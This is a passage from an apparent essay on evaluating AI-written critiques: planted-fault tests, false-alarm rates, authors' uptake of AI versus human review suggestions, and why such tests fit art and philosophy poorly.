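Testing with planted faults, such as the contradictions that Teo and colleagues inserted into papers, avoids both the errors in human reference lists and raters' preference for longer critiques. With 200 planted faults and a detection rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and it is easy to add more faults to narrow it.

A detection rate is only meaningful alongside a false alarm rate, because a critic that objects to every sentence will find every planted fault. The false alarm rate can be measured by running the same critic on the unaltered papers. If the critic objects to the altered passage 60% of the time and to the original passage 25% of the time, the difference of 35 percentage points is a fairer measure of its skill. The test still doesn't measure whether the critic's other points are sound, or whether it can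 tell a serious fault from a trivial one.

Authors' responses to critiques are the most realistic evidence, because authors know the work and have a reason to improve it. But their responses depend on how much effort a critique takes to act on, as well as on its quality. In Zhong and colleagues' data, programmers adopted a much smaller share of suggestions from AI agents than from human reviewers, and some of that gap could reflect trust in colleagues or the kinds of change each reviewer commented on. Authors also tend to prefer favourable reviews. A fairer comparison would randomly assign human or AI critiques to similar pieces of work, hide the source, and have people who hadn't seen the critiques judge the revised versions.

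### Art and philosophy

None of these tests transfers well to critiques of art. A painting is usually finished when the critic sees it, and there is no correct revision that a good interpretation should produce. Researchers could plant factual errors in the information about a painting, such as a wrong date or school, but that would test the critic's knowledge and not the depth of the interpretation.

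Philosophical arguments are an intermediate case. Researchers can plant an invalid step or a change in the meaning of a word and check whether a critic notices it. But many of the best objections attack a premise that the author sincerely holds, and researchers can't plant such a fault without first deciding who is right. Revision is an unreliable test too, because the right response to the sound objection in the Aunt Dahlia example is to abandon the argument, while an author who misses its force may only add a paragraph of defence. For such critiques, careful human rating is still the best standard available, preferably by several people who discuss their disagreements before settling on a score, as Cooper and colleagues' raters did.
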